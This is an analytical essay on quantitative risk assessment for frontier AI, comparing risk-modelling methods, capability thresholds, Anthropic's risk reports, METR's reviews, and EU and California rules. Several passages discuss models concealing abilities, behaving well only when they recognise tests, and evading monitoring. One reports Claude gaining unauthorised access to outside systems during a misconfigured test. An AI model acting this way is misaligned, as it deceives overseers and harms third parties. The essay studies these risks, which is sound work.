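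Using AI to assess the risk from AI is circular. Language models helped rank the vulnerability tasks by difficulty, wrote the profiles of the imaginary experts and supplied most of the estimates. If language models underestimate how much AI can help an attacker, the same error enters at more than one point, and averaging the estimates from five profiles won't remove it. A developer that used its own model to assess its own products would add a conflict of interest. The problem is worst for loss of control, because an AI system's answer is weak evidence about whether AI systems would mislead people about their abilities or intentions.

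Language models have one advantage over human panels, which is that they can answer, at little expense, the thousands of test questions needed to check very small probabilities. The questions would have to be about events after the models were trained, or the models might repeat answers from their training data.

### A network for judging thresholds

Many AI developers have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to act. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examines the thresholds for cyberattacks and finds that many rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with weak links to evidence of harm. Some use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which nobody can compare with a measurement. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds that mark the point where a risk becomes intolerable.

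The paper proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate how close an AI model is to a risk threshold. Analysts divide a broad concern into measurable variables, estimate the probabilities from benchmarks, expert attacks on the system and other evaluations, and update the network as evidence arrives. The paper illustrates this with phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or sending money, but it does not set a definitive threshold.

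In a network, analysts have to state how their tests are related, which can change a decision. Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards if its model is more likely than not to double the losses from fraud. Before testing, analysts put the chance at 20%. They have a test that gives a warning for 80% of models that would double losses and for 30% of models that wouldn't. After one warning, Bayes' theorem raises the chance to 40%. A warning from a second, independent test with the same error rates raises it to 64%, and the developer has to add the safeguards. But if the second test uses nearly the same questions as the first, its warning adds almost nothing and the chance stays near 40%. A list of the two test scores would look the same in both cases.

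The 80% and 30% are expert judgements if no one has seen how models that double fraud losses perform on the test. Officials must also choose how much harm is intolerable and how sure they need to be before acting, because the network doesn't determine either.

A model's structure can go out of date as well as its numbers. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and extort them. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Analysts who built a network at the start of 2025 might have assumed that the number of skilled people limited the number of attacks. They would have had to redraw the network to correct this assumption, because new test results would only have changed its numbers.

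### How the proposals compare

| Criterion | PRA for AI | Scenario method | Bayesian network for thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with observation | Weak: broad bands and few events to check them against | Weak so far, but some predictions are testable | Possible for common crimes such as phishing |
| Established probabilistic methods | Partial: fault and event trees, then a risk matrix | Strong, apart from some assumed independence | Strong in form |
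| Correction of expert error | Partial: recorded reasons, but the highest estimate stands | Partial: structured elicitation and planted errors, but equal weights | Depends on how analysts obtain the probabilities |
| Completeness | Strongest of the three | Nine scenarios, with no allowance for others | One type of attack worked through |

No proposal does well on every criterion, and their strengths differ because the groups had different aims. A team can examine 60 aspects roughly or a few scenarios closely. It could also combine the two approaches, using PRA for AI to list the dangers and the scenario method to analyse the worst ones.

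All three are weakest on comparison with observation, as Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge of their own framework. The network should be easier to check because phishing is common, although incident records have gaps. The scenario method at least makes predictions specific enough for observation to show they are wrong. If analysts predict that damage will rise tenfold and yearly losses hardly change, they have to find the mistake.

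The scenario method has the strongest probabilistic techniques, but it treats some related quantities as independent. Experts estimate each stage of an attack on the assumption that the previous stage succeeded, and benchmark scores account for some of the dependence between stages. But Murray and colleagues don't link the number of attackers to an attack's chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people.

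Suppose, for example, that AI is equally likely to prove useful or useless to a certain kind of criminal group, and that each group attacks once a year. If it is useful, 200 groups attack, 10% succeed and each success costs $1 million. If it is useless, 100 groups attack, 2% succeed and each success costs $200,000. The damage is $20 million in the first case and $400,000 in the second, an average of $10.2 million. A model that assumes the three factors are independent would multiply their averages and get $5.4 million, which underestimates the risk by almost half.

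The output also needs careful reading, because the simulation includes uncertainty about averages but leaves out chance variation from year to year. For example, an attack that happens once a century and costs $10 billion adds $100 million to average yearly damage. The simulation would produce a curve around $100 million, even though the attack would cost nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year it happened. Murray and colleagues recommend separate risk models for such extreme losses because their method probably understates them.

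### Benchmarks and missing scenarios

A benchmark score is evidence about real harm only if the benchmark tests the skills that limit what attackers can do. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so experts had to judge an AI model's ability to commit fraud from how well it solved technical puzzles. The puzzles' difficulty is also uncertain, since the researchers ranked them by how long the fastest human team took, and a task can take a long time because it is tedious rather than hard.

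The laboratory trial with 153 novices gives reason to doubt such inferences, because AI models' high scores on a written virology test did not lead to more success in the laboratory. Benchmarks may also understate the danger, because a test of separate skills can miss what an AI agent achieves by combining them, and evaluators may fail to elicit a model's full ability.

Such a failure would affect every scenario based on the same tests. Suppose the tests imply average damage of $100 million a year, but there is a 10% chance that evaluators missed abilities that would raise it to $2 billion. The average is then $290 million, and more than two thirds of it comes from the chance that the tests were wrong. Murray and colleagues assume in their present method that the evaluations are accurate, but they expect the probability of missed abilities to outweigh every other input once analysts include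 it.

Missing scenarios also make the totals too low. The categories of attacker, target and attack in the method paper allow 560 combinations, and the researchers chose nine, mostly of kinds that had been common. When they combine alternative routes to success, they set the probability of unlisted routes to zero, although they acknowledge that such routes exist. If their other figures were right, the result would be a lower bound. They defended the bias towards familiar attacks by arguing that new kinds would probably remain a small part of the total over the next 12 months, a period that is now ending. Their method doesn't estimate total risk, so nobody can compare its results directly with a limit on the total.

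PRA for AI covers much more, but its taxonomy can't guarantee that the list is complete either. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that its categories and examples may discourage assessors from imagining anything else.

### Loss of control has no baseline

Murray and colleagues believe their method could also apply to loss of control over AI, but their third step is hard to apply there. For cybercrime, the baseline is the damage criminals do without AI, and decades of crime provide some evidence about it. For loss of control, the baseline is zero because the risk doesn't exist without AI. Nobody can therefore express the danger as a percentage increase, or learn from past cases which steps toward losing control are difficult.

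The other steps are hard too. In the cyber scenarios, the motive comes from human attackers, whose number is at least roughly known. For loss of control, analysts would have to estimate how often AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and how often they act on those goals when they could get away with it. Skill benchmarks measure neither. An AI model might also do badly on purpose to hide its abilities, so a low score would be least trustworthy in the most dangerous case.

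PRA for AI avoids the baseline problem because its assessors estimate the whole risk instead of an increase. They can enter loss of control in the same table as fraud or a power failure. But for several steps they would have little evidence beyond their own opinions. The risk level would not show this, so a reader would have to check the log to learn whether a level 8 was based on years of records or a few hours of discussion.

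Analysts can still test parts of the problem, such as whether an AI model evades monitoring in an artificial setting, or how often human supervisors notice planted misbehaviour. These tests would improve some of the estimates in a risk model for loss of control. They would not settle the estimates that are hardest to test, including how likely a capable AI system is to behave the same way when it has a real opportunity to misbehave.

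### The use of unreliable totals

A risk model can be useful even if its overall estimate is too unreliable to believe, because it can help experts find the source of their disagreements. Two experts who put the danger at 1% and 10% may discover that they disagree only about the number of attackers, and they can then look for evidence on that point. Murray and colleagues published their numbers largely for this purpose. A sensitivity analysis can also show what to study next. If nearly all the uncertainty is about how many people would attempt an attack, another benchmark will not help much.

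A ranking of safeguards can be correct even when the estimate of total risk is far off. Suppose one safeguard would halve the chance that an attack succeeds and another would cut the damage from each successful attack by 30%. The first prevents more harm however many attackers there are, so a tenfold error in their number doesn't change the ranking.

Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable. If one safeguard would halve the damage in a $100 million scenario and another would halve it in a $40 million scenario, a threefold error in either figure could reverse the ranking. Estimates from people and a language model differed by more than that for a single scenario. The language model also gave similar probabilities to people but lower quantities, so rankings based on its estimates may undervalue safeguards that reduce the number of attacks.

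The strongest reason to publish detailed estimates is that events can contradict some of them. Murray and colleagues hope to record predictions before uplift trials begin and compare them with the results. One of their scenarios already implies that once AI can solve all the vulnerability tasks, extortion attacks per criminal group will rise enough for security companies to notice. The data will be hard to interpret because AI and crime are both changing quickly. But if AI can solve all the tasks and attacks per group stay flat, the modelers will know which estimate to re-examine first.

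## Risk assessments by AI developers, judged by the criteria

To decide whether to release a system, AI developers usually test what it can do, compare the results with thresholds they have set, add safeguards, and write an argument that the remaining risk is low. They rarely base the decision on a quantitative risk model, and they mostly describe probability and severity in words rather than numbers.

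### What a capability test measures

A capability test shows whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Evaluators usually switch off the model's safeguards first to see its full ability.

In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", which no earlier OpenAI model had received, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the rating justified and reports that this model and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. But the safeguards were off, no security team was watching and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*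 (2026) therefore warns that the result does not show that users of the public version could break into a real company.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate under those conditions is above about 78%. This is good evidence about a hazard, but the risk also depends on the number of attackers, the safeguards, companies' defences and the damage each break-in does. For example, a model that succeeds 90% of the time for two attackers a year causes fewer break-ins than one that succeeds 10% of the time for a hundred attackers a year.

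If a route to catastrophe requires a step that a model can't perform, even after evaluators have tried hard to make it succeed, the developer can rule out that route without estimating anything else. This argument stops working as models improve. According to a blog post on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models now solve nearly all the tasks. A saturated test sets a minimum for a model's ability but no maximum, so it can't show that the model is still too weak to be dangerous.

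### Thresholds as decision rules

When a developer sets a capability threshold, it promises in advance to add stronger safeguards to any model that crosses it, which makes an unwelcome test result harder to explain away. A threshold also lets people act without agreeing on a probability of harm. But whoever sets it is still judging that models below it are safe enough without the extra safeguards. Developers seldom say what probability of harm they consider acceptable.

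Thresholds are also hard to define. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewrote its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The company had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to a news summary, *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

The new version still has this problem. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined how far Anthropic's AI was automating the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A warning threshold is much less useful if people who have seen the same private evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

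Developers can also move their thresholds. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. A revision may correct a badly chosen threshold, but outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a relaxed standard when models are getting close to the threshold. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that the new policy had dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's overall record in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's defence of the policy change as a need for flexibility.

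### The written argument

In its first Risk Report, also from February 2026, Anthropic set out to judge the risk from its systems by considering both their capabilities and its safeguards. This is closer to a risk assessment than a threshold is, because it covers what would happen and not only what a model can do.

Such a report resembles a safety case, in which a developer divides the conclusion "this system is safe enough" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. If the danger is that an AI model pursues goals its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, the developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that it would not try, or that safeguards would stop it. In symbols:

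P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(tries | able) × P(not stopped | able and tries)

Capability tests provide evidence about the first factor, studies of the model's behaviour and training about the second, and tests of monitoring and other safeguards about the third. The formula omits severity because the developer has already limited the assessment to catastrophes.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR. The rating was still "very low" in February 2026. Anthropic raised it to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, though the company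 thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

The August rating rests on eight claims, paraphrased in the table from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). "Pervasive" misalignment affects a model's behaviour in general, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in certain situations.

| Claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| The models have strong abilities that they conceal | Unlikely |
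| Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| The models have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from severe, context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about | Low |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
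| The analysis of possible threats is good enough | Sufficient |
| Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose | Low |

This improves on a single verdict because a critic can dispute one claim without disputing the others. But the wording makes the claims hard to test. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 5% chance that the model has unknown pervasive misalignment, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would contain it. The chance of such misalignment going uncontained is then 5% × 40%, or 2%. The same words could also reasonably mean 0.5% and 75%, which would make the chance about 0.13%, sixteen times lower.

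Combining the claims is also difficult. Anthropic supports the judgement that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, the particular training these models received, and tests of their behaviour. From any one line alone, it judges such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak lines of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose experience with earlier models puts the chance of misalignment at 20%, and each of the other three lines is four times as likely to look reassuring if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. By Bayes' theorem, the chance falls to 0.4%. If a shared flaw makes those three lines count as one, the chance falls only to 6%.

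Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, both the current tests and the record of earlier models could look better than they should. This is a common cause of failure, as in the example of the three backup pumps, but a verbal argument has no factor β to make the assumption about it visible.

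### Why METR agreed with the rating and criticised the report

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's opinion of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

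METR was reassured mostly by the first factor in the formula, the chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that chance is 1%, the chance that the model tries if it is able is 10%, and the chance that nothing stops it if it tries is 30%. The total risk is then 0.03%. If the model's successor is certainly able to cause a catastrophe and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk rises a hundredfold to 3%, even though the training and safeguards are no worse. An assessment that depends on limited capabilities therefore has to be repeated for each more capable model, while a well-supported argument about training or safeguards might last longer.

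METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is the more serious criticism, because it makes the reassuring rating weak evidence of safety. The methods could miss a higher risk in several ways. Besides recognising tests, models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic thinks, or their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. Some context-dependent misalignment might also be harder to find than expected.

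The two organisations' agreement that the risk is "low" therefore does little to validate the report. METR accepted the conclusion largely for its own reasons, much as an engineer might reject the calculation of a bridge's strength but still judge the bridge safe because traffic is light.

METR's reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version therefore had less reason for doubt than METR did, whereas withholding information for security should ideally make readers less certain.

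The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is a second judgement of the same evidence, not a test. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it removed nothing. METR did not change its conclusions during the company's check, and made minor changes, mostly to wording, after receiving Anthropic's feedback. The reviewers record no further response from Anthropic to the criticism.

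The August report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, but an AI system's approval is weak evidence about whether such systems are misaligned.

### Errors that came to light later

Some mistakes in developers' assessments have come to light. Anthropic runs filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, these filters did not cover the platforms on which contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively worsened its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

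The February report came out during those eleven months. An assessor could have tested the filters thoroughly and still misjudged the protection, because the mistake was about where the filters were running. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests but covers only 95% of the traffic. If dangerous requests are spread evenly, about 6% get through, six times the rate in the filter's tests. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, so dangerous requests were probably rarer among them than among the public. But like the Kansas laboratory, the case suggests that assessors tend to overlook ordinary operations.

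Anthropic found another omission while preparing evidence for METR. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the company reported three such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Employees noticed the omission in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

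The prospect of outside review therefore led to a correction before the reviewers had read anything. The larger scan is reassuring only to the extent that it detects incidents. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts by looking for signs such as web addresses, and Claude then examined those transcripts. Anthropic could estimate how many incidents such a scan misses by planting known examples, as Murray and colleagues did when they tested a reviewer with false probabilities.

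The risk report is also incomplete. Ai.rud.is points out that cyberattacks drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else, yet they are not among the four threats that Anthropic rates. OpenAI does rate its models on cybersecurity, so the two companies' overall assurances cover different lists of dangers, and readers can't add up either list to get a total risk.

### Independence and disclosure

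Five days before METR's review came out, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company argues that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators will work at Anthropic and that the company can't veto publication of their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

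In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

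These ties are a good reason for caution, but METR has been willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR issued an updated review that took them into account. Experts' errors should be corrected in this way, which requires an evaluator with access to the evidence and freedom to publish. Gyges's point about authority concerns stopping a company from acting on a bad estimate, which requires legal power that METR lacks.

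The selection of reviewers matters too, since a company could avoid unwelcome findings by hiring lenient ones. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers and to request reviews of Risk Reports. This puts a check on the choice, but an internal one, because the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance structure.

METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is both a safety concern and a commercial one, and outsiders can't separate the two. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers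 can at least see how much of the reasoning they are taking on trust.

METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions a bigger problem, because a second opinion is most valuable when the evidence is ambiguous. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much as possible, partly because outsiders need evidence to judge the evaluators themselves. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was careful or friendly. Cotra adds that published details let competing companies copy one another's safety methods, and that scientists outside the industry have less to gain from moving fast. She accepts that limited time and trade secrets make complete openness impossible.

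### When to assess again

Developers have usually assessed a model when they release it. METR (2026) argued in its June progress report that, for misalignment, assessing a whole company at regular intervals would be much more promising. This seems right, partly because a model can be dangerous before it is released, or even if it is never released. Anthropic's August report covered an internal system, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release.

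Reassessing risk at regular intervals still leaves gaps. The August report covered models up to July 15, and METR's review of its section on misalignment appeared 97 days later, when Anthropic already had newer models. Three months is a long delay if the reassurance depends on the models' limited capabilities. A developer could also name events that require an immediate reassessment, such as a saturated test, a failed safeguard or an unexpected jump in ability. The discovery that the biological filters had not covered the contractors is one example. Such triggers work best when they refer to the assumptions in the argument, so that when an assumption fails, everyone knows which claims to reconsider.

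### What the EU and California require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, Measure 3.3 calls for risk modelling by methods that are at least "state of the art", and Measure 3.4 asks signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimates may be quantitative or qualitative, so a developer can give a probability distribution, a risk matrix or a score such as "moderate".

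Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not settle which methods count as state of the art, and that researchers have not agreed either. This leaves room for better methods, but it would also make it hard for a regulator to show that a developer's method is too weak. The Code is more definite about capabilities, requiring developers to define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, while estimates of risk are optional. A company can thus rely mainly on capability thresholds, despite the gap between hazard and risk, and still follow that part of the Code.

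The Code is stronger on correction. It generally calls for independent outside evaluators, and for a new report when a developer has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. For a developer's most capable models, it generally calls for an update at least every six months.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk, set thresholds and use outside evaluators. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no probability and prescribes no assessment method. Developers must also report serious safety incidents and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their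 models, including unreleased ones.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published framework, so the strength of the obligation depends partly on what the developer wrote. Calvin complained that Anthropic had adopted a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on the internal use of its models. Amodei again defended this as necessary for flexibility. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That should discourage a company from hiding a failed test, but a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that a risk rating of "low" was false.

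### Should regulators demand numbers?

Jackson and colleagues argue that without standard quantitative methods, regulators have only qualitative descriptions and a variety of competing approaches. Such descriptions make it difficult to set limits on risk, prioritize safeguards, or compare policies. Numbers would also reveal disagreements that words hide. Anthropic and METR, for example, were reported to agree, but they would not have been if Anthropic had written "0.1%" and METR "2%".

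The opposing argument is that regulators would get numbers without knowledge behind them. Cotra describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent" and doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become far more powerful. Cotra thinks companies' claims are currently too imprecise to verify, and that getting much more evidence is more urgent. Lewis and colleagues gave similar advice about reactors.

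A required number can also become a target. After Congress demanded a new assessment of the Kansas laboratory, the estimated risk fell to a level that the reviewers did not believe. If a developer could release a model only when its estimated risk was below one in a million, it would have a strong motive to find assumptions that produced such an estimate. Regulators would then rely on the total, the least testable part of the assessment.

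But these objections apply much less to numerical estimates for the individual claims. A developer that calls its monitoring "likely" to prevent harm could predict what share of planted misbehaviour the monitoring will catch, and an outside evaluator could then test the prediction by planting some. If the monitoring caught 57 of 60 cases, its true miss rate for cases of that kind would probably be between 1% and 14%. Regulators could ask for such predictions now, along with a rough range for the total risk and the reasons for its width, without making release depend on that total.
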